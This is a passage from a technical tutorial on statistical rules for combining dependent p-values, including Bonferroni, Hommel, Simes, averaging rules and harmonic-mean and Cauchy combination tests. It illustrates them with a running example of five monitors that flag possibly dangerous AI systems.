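With k = 1, Rüger's rule is Bonferroni's correction. With k at half of an even K, it is twice the median (taking the lower of the two middle values), and with k = K it is the largest p-value. The proof starts from the expected number of p-values at or below kα/K, which under the null is at most K × kα/K = kα. The rule rejects only if at least k p-values are that small. By *Markov's inequality*, this happens with probability at most α. The same inequality shows that an e-value exceeds 20 at most one time in 20 under the null.

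A larger k suits dense signals, where many monitors respond at once. If the rule requires three of five monitors to respond, the threshold for the third smallest p-value at the 5% level is 0.03, compared with Bonferroni's 0.01 for the smallest. But k must be fixed before the results come in, when nobody knows how many monitors a new kind of danger will trigger.

Gerhard Hommel's rule of 1983 removes the choice. It takes the smallest of the K Rüger values and multiplies it by

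h = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

This multiplier is 2.28 for five tests, 2.93 for ten and 5.19 for a hundred. Hommel's correction is therefore much smaller than a Bonferroni correction for the choice, which would treat it as a choice among K separate tests and use a multiplier of K.

To see why h is enough, we divide the interval from 0 to α/h into K equal steps and give a p-value 1 point if it falls in the first step, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, and 0 beyond the last step. Under the null, an exact p-value falls in each step with probability α/(Kh), so its expected score is h × α/(Kh) = α/K, and the expected total for the K p-values is α. If Hommel's rule rejects, then for some k at least k of the p-values lie in the first k steps. Each of these scores at least 1/k, so the total is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the total is at least 1 with probability at most α, so the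 rule also rejects with probability at most α.

In the running example, all five Rüger values equal 0.05, so the freedom to choose k doesn't help the developer. Hommel's rule still corrects for that choice, which raises the combined p-value to 2.28 × 0.05 = 0.114.

R. J. Simes's rule of 1986 is Hommel's without the multiplier, and it gives 0.05 here. When the p-values are independent, its false alarm rate does not exceed α. It also remains valid under some kinds of positive dependence, roughly those in which the other p-values never tend to be lower when one is higher. Chen and colleagues note that the rule has been proved valid for a large class of dependence structures, but that even these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Vovk and colleagues simulated a million test statistics in which almost every pair had a correlation of 0.9 but the last statistic was negatively correlated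 with the rest, and that one exception was enough to break the standard condition for Simes's rule. There is also no good reason to assume such a condition for the five danger signals, as the first section explained. If it fails, the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% Simes test can reach 11.4% with five signals and 26% with a hundred.

Vovk and colleagues prove that a *symmetric* rule, meaning one that ignores the order of the p-values, can never give a smaller value than Simes's if it is valid under every dependence. Their proof uses the same pattern as the running example. Suppose that on 5% of safe systems the five monitors return 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in random order, and that on the other 95% they all return 1. Each monitor then returns 0.01 on 1% of safe systems, 0.02 or less on 2%, and so on up to 5%, so every p-value is valid. But the full set of five appears on 5% of safe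 systems, so a symmetric rule that gave it a combined p-value below 0.05 would raise too many false alarms.

So a rule that is valid under every dependence cannot give a p-value below 1 in 20 for the evidence that Fisher's rule puts at 1 in 14,000. This limit comes from a contrived dependence in which the monitors always alarm together on the same safe systems but never agree on how strongly. Nobody would expect five real monitors to behave like this, but the guarantee has to hold for every dependence, including this one.

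### Averages and their multipliers

The plain average of several p-values is not a valid p-value, even though averaging seems natural when tests of similar quality address one question. Two tests are enough to show this. Let the first p-value be uniform between 0 and 1. Whenever it is at or below 0.10, let the second be 0.10 minus the first, so that 0.02 goes with 0.08 and 0.07 with 0.03. Otherwise let the two be equal. The second p-value is then also uniform, so both are valid. Their average is exactly 0.05 whenever the first is at or below 0.10, which happens on 10% of safe systems, while a valid p-value would be at or below 0.05 on at most 5% of them.

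Doubling the average of the p-values gives a valid p-value, however many tests there are. Suppose the average is at most c on a fraction q of safe systems. Each p-value has a mean of at least q/2 on those systems, because its mean is lowest if they are the systems where it is smallest, and its values there are spread evenly between 0 and q. The average of the p-values therefore also has a mean of at least q/2 on those systems. That mean is at most c, so q is at most 2c. Ludger Rüschendorf proved this result in 1982. In the example, the average is 0.03, so the combined p-value is 0.06.

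*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) extends the idea to other means. For the geometric mean, the same argument works with logarithms. The logarithm of a number uniform between 0 and q has a mean of ln q − 1, so q is at most e times c, and multiplying the geometric mean by e (2.718) gives a valid p-value. Lutz Mattner had noticed this earlier. The exact multiplier is slightly smaller, 2.52 for three tests and 2.70 for five, and Vovk and Wang see no practical point in refining e for more tests than that. The geometric mean in the example is 0.026, which gives a combined p-value of 0.071.

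The harmonic mean is K divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/pᵢ. Here the argument breaks down, because the mean of 1/p over the interval from 0 to q is infinite, and the multiplier has to grow with K. Using results from financial mathematics, where banks ask how large a sum of losses can be when they know each loss's distribution but not the dependence, Vovk and Wang find the exact multiplier for three or more tests:

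a = (y + K)² / ((y + 1)K), where y is the positive solution of y² = K((y + 1) ln(y + 1) − y).

The ratio of a to ln K approaches 1 as K grows, but very slowly. Replacing a with ln K is not valid for any finite number of tests.

| Number of tests | ln K | Exact multiplier | Ratio of the two | Worst false alarm rate at a nominal 5% if ln K is the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 12.5% |
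| 5 | 1.61 | 3.56 | 2.21 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 4.56 | 1.98 | 9.9% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 7.46 | 1.62 | 8.1% |
| 400 | 5.99 | 9.07 | 1.51 | 7.6% |

The harmonic mean in the example is 0.022, so the combined p-value is 3.56 × 0.022 = 0.078. The ratios in the table are easy to mistake for the multipliers, and in a 2018 version of the paper, Vovk and Wang printed the ratios under a heading that named the multiplier. A developer who took 2.21 from the 2018 table would get 0.048 and wrongly reject at the 5% level.

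For quick use, Vovk and Wang offer the multipliers e × ln K, which is valid for three or more tests, and 2 ln K, which is valid for ten or more. They also prove that if a multiple of one of these means is valid at one significance level, it is valid at every level, so someone who tests only at 5% cannot safely use a smaller multiplier.

The next table compares the rules on the running example and on the previous section's variant, where the fifth signal is 0.99 instead of 0.05.

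| Rule | Original five signals | Fifth signal at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Rüger with k = 3 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Hommel | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Twice the arithmetic mean | 0.060 | 0.436 |
| e times the geometric mean | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| 3.56 times the harmonic mean | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| Fisher, which assumes independence | 0.00007 | 0.0007 |

The arithmetic mean is sensitive to a single monitor that disagrees with the rest. To reject at the 5% level with five signals, the p-values must add up to no more than 0.125, so one value above that prevents rejection whatever the other four are. A large p-value has little effect on the harmonic mean, because its reciprocal is small.

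The ranking of the rules depends on the pattern of p-values, and the pattern in the table favors Bonferroni's correction. If all five monitors are copies and return the same p-value, twice the arithmetic mean doubles it, Hommel's rule multiplies it by 2.28, the harmonic rule by 3.56 and Bonferroni's correction by 5. In simulations for the 2018 version, Vovk and Wang varied how much data the tests shared. Bonferroni's correction had the most power when the tests were almost independent, and the arithmetic and geometric means did better when the tests overlapped heavily. The geometric mean did reasonably well in most settings.

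A developer can't pick the rule after seeing the p-values without losing the validity guarantee, but can apply two rules and double the smaller result. This is valid because each rule's output is itself a p-value, so Bonferroni's correction applies to the two results. In the original example, Bonferroni gives 0.05 and the arithmetic rule gives 0.06, so the combined p-value is 0.10.

The developer may also trust some monitors more than others. Twice a *weighted* average of the p-values is also valid, and if one monitor has a weight w above one half, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1/w. With a weight of 0.6 on one monitor and 0.1 on each of the others, the combined p-value is the favoured monitor's p-value plus a sixth of the sum of the rest. If the favoured monitor returned 0.01, the result is 0.033, which is below the limit of 0.05 for symmetric rules. If it returned 0.05, the result is 0.067.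 Knowing which monitor to trust therefore helps, but only if the developer commits to the weights before seeing the p-values.

### Rules that leave nothing on the table

Some of these rules are more cautious than validity under every dependence requires. A valid rule is admissible if no other valid rule gives a combined p-value that is never larger and sometimes smaller. Vovk and colleagues worked out which rules are admissible. For two tests, the only admissible symmetric rule is Bonferroni's correction, which doubles the smaller p-value. It is always at least as good as doubling the average, because twice the average of two p-values is their sum, which is never less than twice the smaller one.

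For three or more tests, their main result describes the form that every admissible *homogeneous* rule must take. A rule is homogeneous if halving every p-value halves the result, as it does for all the rules so far. At each level α, an admissible homogeneous rule converts every p-value to an e-value using a function called a *calibrator*, which here depends on α. It then averages the e-values, possibly with unequal weights, and rejects when the average reaches 1/α.

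Bonferroni's correction is equivalent to a test that averages e-values. At the 5% level with five signals, a p-value of 0.01 or less becomes an e-value of 100, and any larger p-value becomes 0. Under the null, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 = 1, as an e-value requires. If one of the five p-values is 0.01 or less, the average e-value is 20, which meets the 5% rejection threshold of 1/0.05.

For twice the arithmetic mean at the same level, the conversion is 40 − 800p. The five p-values in the original example become 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0, and their average of 16 is below the threshold of 20. Any p-value above 0.05 becomes negative, and a p-value of 0.99 becomes −752, which outweighs the other four. E-values cannot be negative, so the new rule replaces every negative number with zero. The expected value under the null is then exactly 1, so the new rule is still valid, and it rejects whenever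 the old one did. When the fifth p-value is 0.99, the new rule gives a combined p-value of 0.067 instead of 0.436.

The other means improve similarly in the same variant, with the geometric rule falling from 0.129 to 0.077 and the harmonic rule from 0.085 to 0.078. None of the three changes in the original example, where no p-value is large enough to do harm. As Vovk and colleagues observe, the decision of an admissible homogeneous rule at level α does not depend on how far a p-value lies above α. At the 5% level, monitors that return 0.06 and 0.99 count the same. This prevents one large p-value from masking four small ones, but it also means that a monitor that detects nothing unusual cannot offset the others.

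Hommel's rule gains more. Its proof assigned points to each p-value, and the rule rejects only when some single k accounts for a total of at least 1. The proof doesn't need that restriction, so a better rule rejects whenever the points total at least 1. Take the original example at the 8% level, where each step is 0.007 wide. The p-value of 0.01 falls in the second step, 0.02 in the third and 0.03 in the fifth, and the other two get no points. The total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 = 1.03, so the new rule rejects. The lowest level at which it rejects is 0.076, a third below Hommel's 0.114. That reduction is the largest possible with five signals. Vovk and colleagues call this the *grid harmonic* rule. With many tests its advantage over Hommel's can approach a factor of ln K, whereas the improved harmonic mean gains very little over the original.

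The grid harmonic rule is admissible among symmetric rules, and among all rules if the number of tests is not prime. For two or three tests, an asymmetric rule beats it, and Wang guesses that the same is true for five. Bonferroni's correction is admissible for any number of tests, so any valid rule that improves on it for some p-values must do worse for others. Rüger's rules with k below K are also admissible, after a trivial change for p-values of exactly zero.

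### Gains from exchangeability and from random draws

An admissible rule can still be improved on by rules that assume a little about the dependence or use more than the p-values. *Combining exchangeable p-values* (Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas, 2025) studies one such assumption, exchangeability, which holds when a researcher repeats one randomised procedure on the same data, for instance by splitting a dataset at random many times. A developer would get exchangeable p-values by running the same judge model on several random samples of one system's transcripts.

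Their version of "twice the average" takes the p-values in the order in which they arrive. After each one, the researcher doubles the average so far, and the combined p-value is the smallest of these numbers:

min over m of 2 × (p₁ + … + pₘ)/m.

The last number in the sequence is the ordinary rule's value, so the new rule can never do worse. Keeping the best of K results would normally inflate the false alarm rate, but a stronger form of Markov's inequality prevents that here. For exchangeable quantities that cannot be negative, the probability that *any* running average exceeds a threshold obeys the same bound as the probability for a single average. This is because, given the average of the first m + 1 quantities, the expected average of the first m is the same. In reverse order, the running averages therefore behave like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance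 of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

The bound holds for a sequence of any length, so a researcher using this rule can keep adding p-values and stop when the result stabilizes. The harmonic and Hommel versions do not allow this without modification, because their conversions to e-values depend on the number of tests.

A rule can gain from exchangeability only by using the order of the p-values. Gasparin and colleagues prove that any symmetric rule valid for exchangeable p-values is valid for all p-values, because randomly shuffling any set of p-values makes them exchangeable and doesn't change the result of a symmetric rule. Exchangeability therefore cannot reduce the factor of 2 in the ordinary rule, which is symmetric.

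The gain can be substantial. In one of their examples, three p-values are usually independent but are identical 10% of the time. At the 5% level, one and a half times the median rejects a false null 51% of the time, while the exchangeable version does so 62% of the time. Exchangeability has to hold only under the null, so a researcher can put the most promising tests first, but sorting by the p-values themselves would invalidate the test. Gasparin and colleagues simulated ten studies that shared some data and each had 10 to 100 observations of its own. The combined test had more power when the largest studies came first.

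The five danger signals are not exchangeable, since a probe and a behavioural evaluation have different error patterns. The developer can make them exchangeable by shuffling them, but the result then depends on the shuffle. The running rule gives 0.02 in the original order, from 0.01 to 0.05, and 0.06 in the reverse order. Of the 120 possible orders, 73 give 0.05 or less.

Gasparin and colleagues also describe a more direct use of chance. Draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the data, and replace twice the average by

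2 × average / (2 − U).

This is valid under every dependence and always smaller than the ordinary rule's value. In the example it lies between 0.03 and 0.06, and it is at most 0.05 whenever U is at most 0.8. A simpler rule of this type reports one of the K p-values chosen at random.

Two developers with the same evidence could thus reach opposite conclusions because of a random number, which is hard to defend when the question is whether one particular system is dangerous. Someone could also abuse the rule by redrawing U until it is close to zero, which gives the plain average, whose false alarm rate can be twice the intended one. Gasparin and colleagues warn about this and suggest taking the randomness from the data. If one p-value is known to be independent of all the others, it can serve as U, and a small value then also counts as evidence. They see less danger in an external draw when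 an automated pipeline screens many transcripts with no human in the loop.

For exchangeable p-values, they recommend the improved version of Hommel's rule if the strength of the dependence is unknown, and the improved "twice the median" rule if the dependence is probably strong. In their simulations with 100 p-values, the ranking of the rules almost reversed when they raised the correlation parameter from 0.1 to 0.9.

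## Heavy-tailed rules: the harmonic mean and Cauchy combination p-values

A rule that is valid under every dependence must control the false alarm rate even under contrived dependences that nobody expects to meet. Two rules proposed in the late 2010s were therefore designed to control it only approximately, and only under the kinds of dependence common in research.

Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, objected that Bonferroni's correction penalizes researchers for looking at more data. His main examples come from genetics, where one study may test millions of variants and each extra test makes the significance threshold stricter for all the others. He proposed using the harmonic mean of the p-values directly as a p-value, without the multiplier needed to make it valid under every form of dependence. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*,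 proposed a similar rule based on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no mean. Both rules require only the p-values as input.

### Two formulas, one answer

Wilson's combined p-value is the harmonic mean itself, K / (1/p₁ + … + 1/p_K), which is 0.022 in the running example.

Liu and Xie turn each p-value into a Cauchy score, average the scores, and look up the average in the standard Cauchy distribution:

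T = (1/K) Σ tan(π(0.5 − pᵢ)), and the combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

The five scores are 31.8, 15.9, 10.6, 7.9 and 6.3. Their average is 14.5, which again gives 0.022. The results agree because, for small p-values, the Cauchy score is almost exactly 1/p divided by π, as Fang, Chang and colleagues (2021) show in *Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent p-values with asymptotic robustness*. At a p-value of 0.05 the discrepancy is less than 1%.

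A combined p-value of 0.022 is less than half of Bonferroni's 0.05 and about 300 times larger than Fisher's. The rule that gives it can't be valid under every dependence, because no symmetric rule with that guarantee can go below Simes's value, which is 0.05 here. The harmonic mean never exceeds Simes's value, so using it always requires some assumption about the dependence.

With conformal p-values, the two rules have the practical advantage that adding monitors doesn't raise the lowest possible combined p-value. With 99 reference cases, no p-value can be lower than 0.01. Five p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.01 under either rule, but to 0.05 under Bonferroni's correction.

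Wilson derived the harmonic mean rule from Bayesian model averaging, which weighs a group of rival alternatives together against a single null. For each alternative, he takes the maximised likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under the best-fitting version of that alternative than under the null. If the alternative has two extra parameters, the p-value equals one over this ratio under standard large-sample theory. The average ratio is then one over the harmonic mean of the p-values. This derivation suggests that the rule suits mutually exclusive alternatives, of which at most one is true, whereas Fisher's suits independent tests whose nulls may all be false. A developer whose monitors each look for a different kind of misbehaviour is closer to Wilson's case.

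### Why dependence matters so little

The harmonic mean rule gives each p-value p the score 1/p. Under the null, a score exceeds x with probability 1/x, because p falls below 1/x with that probability. The rule rejects at level 1/x when the average of the K scores exceeds x, or equivalently when their sum exceeds Kx.

Suppose first that the monitors are independent. With scores this heavy-tailed, a very large sum nearly always comes from one enormous score rather than several fairly large ones. For the average to exceed x, one score must therefore exceed about Kx. Each monitor has probability 1/(Kx) of producing such a score, so the probability that any of the K monitors does is about 1/x. Now suppose the monitors are identical. Their average exceeds x when their shared score does, which also has probability 1/x. The two probabilities match because independence gives K times as many chances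 of a false alarm, each K times less likely.

For Cauchy scores the cancellation is exact at every level. A standard Cauchy variable has characteristic function e^(−|t|), which determines its distribution. The average of K independent copies has characteristic function (e^(−|t|/K))^K = e^(−|t|), so it is also standard Cauchy. The average of K identical copies is the original variable. The Cauchy rule therefore has exactly the intended false alarm rate whether the p-values are independent or identical, provided they are exact.

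Fisher's rule lacks this protection because its scores grow too slowly. Fang and colleagues calculate that a p-value of one in a million adds three times as much to Fisher's sum as a p-value of 0.01 does. It adds 10,000 times as much to the harmonic sum.

The cancellation works only if the tail is heavy to the right degree. Statisticians measure heaviness with a *tail index* γ, where the probability that a score exceeds x is about x^(−γ), up to a constant. A smaller γ means a heavier tail. The harmonic and Cauchy scores both have γ = 1. With γ = 2 (scores of 1/√p), a threshold set in the far tail for five independent monitors produces five times the permitted number of false alarms if the monitors are identical. With γ = 1/2 (scores of 1/p²), identical monitors produce less than half the permitted number. As γ approaches zero, the largest score alone determines the result, and the rule becomes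 Bonferroni's.

Wilson (2020), in *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests*, compares the rules along this scale with the worst-case thresholds of Vovk and Wang. The rule with scores of 1/p² gives 0.041 in the running example, between the harmonic mean and Bonferroni. This is only a small improvement over Bonferroni, but the rule's false alarm rate is at most twice the nominal level under any dependence and for any number of tests. The harmonic mean's worst-case false alarm rate keeps growing with the number of tests. Wilson puts it at 6.2 times the nominal level for 1,000 tests at the 1% level, but uses ln K as the worst-case multiplier, which is too small for any finite number of tests. The exact multiplier of 10.1 gives about nine times the nominal level.

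### The dispute over the harmonic mean

Treating the harmonic mean directly as a p-value rejects true null hypotheses slightly too often, so Wilson supplied stricter thresholds. These assume that the p-values are independent, and they use the Landau distribution, the limiting distribution for the average of many reciprocal p-values.

| Number of tests | Threshold at nominal 5% | At nominal 1% | At nominal 0.1% |
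|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.0094 | 0.00099 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.0090 | 0.00099 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.027 | 0.0084 | 0.00098 |

The correction hardly matters at the 0.1% level, but at the 5% level a developer who skips it has a false alarm rate of about 6% with five independent signals and about 9% with a thousand.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values*, later proved that the uncorrected rule rejects too often at every level between 0 and 1. Their proof for independent p-values uses Simes's combined p-value, which is exactly uniform in that case. The harmonic mean is never larger, so it falls below any given level with at least that probability. The inequality is strict, and it also holds under several forms of negative dependence. At a fixed level, the necessary multiplier grows without limit as tests are added, even under independence, so no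 constant multiplier can correct the rule for every number of tests. They recommend Simes's rule or the Cauchy rule instead.

Conformal p-values are a partial exception because they take only a finite set of values. With 99 reference cases, the harmonic mean of five p-values can be as low as 0.01 only if all five are 0.01, which almost never happens when the monitors are independent. The uncorrected rule is therefore extremely conservative at the 1% level, but Chen and colleagues show that it can still reject too often at other levels.

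A more public argument concerned dependence. Later in 2019, the statisticians Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols published a letter in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) alleging four errors in Wilson's paper, which had appeared in the same journal. Their main example was a model of dependent p-values with a correlation parameter of 0.2, in which Wilson's rule had a false alarm rate of 9% at a nominal 5% level, even with his stricter thresholds.

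Wilson (2019), in *Trade-offs in Model Averaging Using Multilevel Tests*, accepted the number but denied that it exposed an error. His original paper had stated that the assumption of independence "can be relaxed", and he conceded that a critic could fairly have asked for more qualification, which he gave in the reply. The rule is robust to dependence as α approaches zero if, for every pair of tests, the probability that one p-value is below x given that the other is below x approaches zero as x does. His critics' model appeared to satisfy this condition, and in his simulations the false alarm rate converged to the nominal level as that level became small.

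Wilson's theorem about small α and his critics' simulation at 5% were both correct. The simulation is more useful to anyone who tests at 5%. The rule's false alarm rate nearly doubled under a mild correlation, so "robust to dependence" was too strong a description. Wilson himself found that Simes's and Bonferroni's rules controlled the false alarm rate in the same model.

He had also found two mistakes of his own, described in Wilson (2019), *Updated correction*. Both concern using the harmonic mean to search many overlapping groups of tests for those that contain a signal. The original paper used a threshold that depended on the size of the group, when it should have depended on the total number of tests. It also applied two adjustments in the wrong order. Versions of his software before 3.0 contained one or both mistakes. Neither affects a single combined test of all the p-values.

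After the correction, the harmonic procedure finds groups of signals more easily than Bonferroni's correction does, but single signals less easily. With five signals, the corrected threshold at the 5% level is roughly 0.04. The strongest signal in the running example has a p-value of 0.01, which becomes 0.05 after adjustment for the number of tests. That just meets Bonferroni's 0.05 threshold, but the harmonic procedure does not accept it. The two strongest signals have a harmonic mean of 0.013, which the same adjustment turns into 0.033, so the harmonic procedure accepts them as a pair.

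Wilson's data illustrate the second half of this. In a study of neuroticism in 170,911 people, the strongest variant on chromosome 3 had a p-value of 2.4 in 100 million. That passes geneticists' conventional threshold but fails Bonferroni's correction for 6.5 million variants. It also failed the harmonic mean test, because no comparably strong variants accompanied it. A follow-up with related traits had also failed to confirm the variant.

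### When p-values are nearly independent close to zero

Liu and Xie's theorem allows arbitrary correlations between test statistics but, as Yang and Xue point out, assumes that each pair is jointly normal. The theorem is therefore narrower than the paper's title, which claims accuracy under "arbitrary dependency structures".

Normality matters because of *tail dependence*, the tendency of very small p-values to occur together. If two monitors have jointly normal scores with a correlation of 0.5, and one p-value is below 0.05, the other is also below 0.05 with probability 24%. That probability falls to 5% at a threshold of 0.001 and to 0.4% at one in a million. Statisticians call such p-values *asymptotically independent* because the probability approaches zero as the threshold shrinks, even though the scores remain correlated.

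Gui, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests*, studied this case for a fixed number of tests as α approaches zero. In the limit, the heavy-tailed rules are valid, but they also become equivalent to Bonferroni's. The validity is uniform, meaning that if all correlations stay within some bound short of perfect correlation, a single small enough α works for all of them. Both results hold because the largest score dominates the sum. Only the smallest p-value then matters, so dependence among the others does no harm, but they also add no evidence.

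The harmonic mean p-value can quickly approach the Bonferroni p-value as the smallest p-value shrinks. Suppose five signals have p-values of 0.01, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their harmonic mean is 0.046, and the Bonferroni p-value is 0.050. If the smallest p-value is 0.0001 instead, the results are 0.0004996 and 0.0005. Gui, Jiang and Wang observed the same convergence at moderately small levels in their experiments.

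Long, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, had already extended the Cauchy approximation beyond normal scores to six families of *copulas*, functions that describe how p-values vary together when each is uniform on its own. They also proved that, under some conditions, the Cauchy rule is at least as powerful as the smallest p-value when the number of tests becomes large, which is reassuring but not much of an advance on Bonferroni.

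### When small p-values come together

Test statistics can remain dependent far into the tail. Suppose a developer divides two correlated scores by one shared, noisy estimate of their spread, so that the results follow a joint t-distribution. When the estimate is too small, both scores become extreme together. With 3 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that the second p-value is small given that the first is small approaches 31%, rather than zero, as the level gets stricter.

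Two papers from 2025 independently worked out the theory for such cases. Both assume only that the joint behaviour of the p-values settles into a stable pattern as they approach zero, a condition called *multivariate regular variation*, which allows any strength of tail dependence.

Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests*, prove that under this condition the harmonic mean's false alarm rate approaches α exactly, whatever the tail dependence. The reason is surprisingly simple. When the scores 1/pᵢ are extreme, their overall size R becomes independent of how R divides among the monitors, and R exceeds r with probability of about c/r for some constant c. Let θᵢ be monitor i's share of R. The average score then exceeds t with probability of about

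(c/t) × E[(θ₁ + … + θ_K)/K].

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the parts are dependent. Each monitor's score exceeds t with probability 1/t, so c × E[θᵢ] = 1. The whole expression therefore equals 1/t, regardless of how the scores depend on each other.

Bonferroni's correction replaces the sum of the shares with the largest share. The largest share is smaller than the sum unless one monitor holds the whole sum, so the correction leaves part of the permitted false alarm rate unused whenever small p-values coincide. In the limit, its false alarm rate is 84% of α for the two t-distributed monitors above and 20% of α for five identical monitors.

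The Cauchy rule falls in between. Its false alarm rate is at most α in the limit, and it can be lower because Cauchy scores can be negative. If a tiny p-value from one monitor tends to come with a p-value near 1 from another, the two scores partly cancel. Harmonic scores are always positive, so they cannot cancel. Chakraborty and colleagues study heavy-tailed rules for which doubling all the scores doubles the combined score. They prove that among these rules, only the harmonic mean, with or without fixed weights, is exactly calibrated under every tail dependence.

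This result is compatible with the proof by Chen and colleagues, although one describes the harmonic mean as exactly calibrated and the other as too generous at every level. Under independence, the false alarm rate exceeds α at every level, but the relative excess disappears as α approaches zero, as the last column of Wilson's thresholds shows.

*Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (Gui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that rules with a tail index of 1 or less are valid in the limit, and that an index of exactly 1 gives the most power among them. Such a rule beats Bonferroni in the limit if and only if the p-values are not asymptotically independent and the signals are not extremely sparse. Both conditions make sense because the harmonic mean adds nothing to one small p-value unless others are small too. The advantage grows as the dependence strengthens,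 and is greatest when small p-values always occur together, which is where Bonferroni's correction for the number of tests is least necessary.

Tail dependence is plausible for the five danger signals because one odd input can raise all of them at once. The adjusted Stouffer rule failed on the harmless oddities, the 1% of safe cases where all five p-values are typically about 0.005. The harmonic and Cauchy rules both combine these p-values to 0.005, while Bonferroni gives 0.025. Ordinary safe cases almost never reach a value as low as 0.005, so the true rate of such values among safe cases can't be much above 1%. The two heavy-tailed rules are therefore wrong by a factor of two at most, which is very good for rules that use no information about the dependence.

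It is harder to say how much a developer would gain in practice, because that depends on how often very small p-values coincide across monitors, both on safe systems and on dangerous ones. With 99 safe cases, only about five p-values fall below 0.05 on any one monitor, which is far too few to measure tail dependence. The developer can use the rule without measuring it, because within the theory's conditions the harmonic mean is approximately valid at small α with or without tail dependence. However, the developer would not know whether the rule does better than Bonferroni.

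### How both theories can be right

Vovk and Wang proved that the harmonic mean of five p-values needs a multiplier of 3.56, whereas under the 2025 theory it needs none. Both results are correct. They differ in whether the dependence or the level is chosen first.

The recent theory shows that, under any fixed, well-behaved dependence among the monitors, the ratio of the false alarm rate to α approaches 1 as α shrinks toward 0. The worst-case theory instead considers the most damaging of all possible dependences at each α, so the dependence can change as α shrinks. With five tests, for every α, some dependence gives a false alarm rate that is 3.56 times α or arbitrarily close to it.

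Suppose a developer tests at the 1% level with the contrived monitors from the discussion of Simes's rule. On 2.28% of safe systems, the five monitors return 0.0046, 0.0091, 0.0137, 0.0183 and 0.0228 in random order, and on all other safe systems they return 1. Each p-value is valid by itself. The harmonic mean of those five values is 0.01, so the false alarm rate is 2.28%, more than twice the intended rate.

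If the developer moves to the 0.5% level, these monitors never cause a false alarm, because their harmonic mean never falls that low. But halving the five p-values and the share of safe systems on which they appear creates new monitors that break the rule at 0.5% in the same way. Every level therefore has some dependence that breaks the rule, though no single dependence does so at all levels.

The recent theory seems the better guide for a developer if α is small and the monitors' errors have no special relationship to it, because the worst case requires p-values that coincide at just the right sizes for that α. Gui, Jiang and Wang's uniform result strengthens this view for normal scores. But a limit theorem does not specify how small α must be, and Goeman and colleagues' simulation shows that 5% can be too large. A developer who relies on the worst-case guarantee does not have to judge whether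 α is small enough.

### Ordinary levels with very many tests

Most of these theorems also assume that the number of tests stays fixed or grows slowly as α approaches zero. Users, however, often combine thousands of p-values at the 5% level. Ota (2026), in *Fixed-Level Calibration of the Cauchy Combination Test*, studies how the Cauchy rule behaves in this setting.

The model is about as simple as dependence can be. Each normal score is

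Zᵢ = √ρ V + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ,

where V is a random factor common to all K tests and εᵢ is noise specific to test i. Any two scores have correlation ρ. The p-values are one-sided, so large scores give small ones.

When V is positive, it shifts every score upwards by a small amount. Cauchy scores rise so steeply in the tail that even a slight shift noticeably increases their typical average. With a few tests this drift is small compared with the random contribution of the largest score. The random contribution to the average does not grow with K, though, and the drift does. Ota shows that for small ρ the average behaves like a standard Cauchy variable plus a normal variable with standard deviation of about 0.6s, where

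s = √ρ × (log K)^(3/2).

The usual cutoff is therefore accurate in the limit if and only if s approaches zero, or equivalently, ρ(log K)³ → 0. If s grows without bound, the false alarm rate approaches one half.

This condition is hard to meet. With 20,000 tests, s equals 1 when the correlation is only 0.001. Some distortion is tolerable, since Ota's limiting formula gives a false alarm rate of about 6% at a nominal 5% when the correlation is 0.016. In simulations, the rate rose above 15% when s reached 10, which happens at a correlation of about 0.10 with 20,000 tests and about 0.07 with 80,000. The formula explains the size of this error. When s is 10, the drift has a standard deviation of 6. The 5% cutoff for a Cauchy variable is 6.3, so the drift alone exceeds it about 15% of the time.

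The theorems for small α do not capture this because the cutoff grows as α shrinks. At α = 10⁻⁶, the cutoff is about 318,000, so a drift of 6 is negligible.

Ota's correction keeps the statistic and changes the cutoff. The new reference distribution is the Cauchy-plus-normal mixture, and when s is 10, the 5% cutoff roughly doubles. The user needs to know ρ, but can estimate it from one set of p-values when there are thousands of tests. The common factor moves all the scores together, so the variance among them is about 1 − ρ, and one minus the observed variance estimates ρ. In the simulations that varied s up to 10, the recalibrated rule's false alarm rate never exceeded about 7.5%. At stronger correlations, the rule becomes too conservative at the 5% level. Where the original cutoff is already accurate, the new one loses no power in the limit.

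The repair loses some of the appeal of a heavy-tailed rule because it relies on a model in which one factor affects every test equally. Ota leaves open whether it works with several factors or with blocks of related tests. Real signals also widen the spread of the scores, which makes the estimate of ρ too low and the cutoff too lenient. This adds rejections but no false alarms under the global null.

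With two-sided p-values, the main drift cancels because a positive and a negative V have the same effect, so a different calculation is needed. The result is relevant to a developer who scores 20,000 transcripts from one model and combines all the p-values into one, because a quirk of the model's style could easily correlate them by 0.1. It does not apply directly to five signals.

Recalibration matters less when only a few of many tests carry a signal, because one very small p-value produces a score so large that doubling the cutoff makes no difference. Ota shows that, with either cutoff, the Cauchy rule then detects signals above the same limiting strength as Bonferroni's rule. If ten tests in 10,000 carry a signal, the limiting formula gives a strength of about 2.1 standard deviations.

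### A p-value near 1 can hide the others

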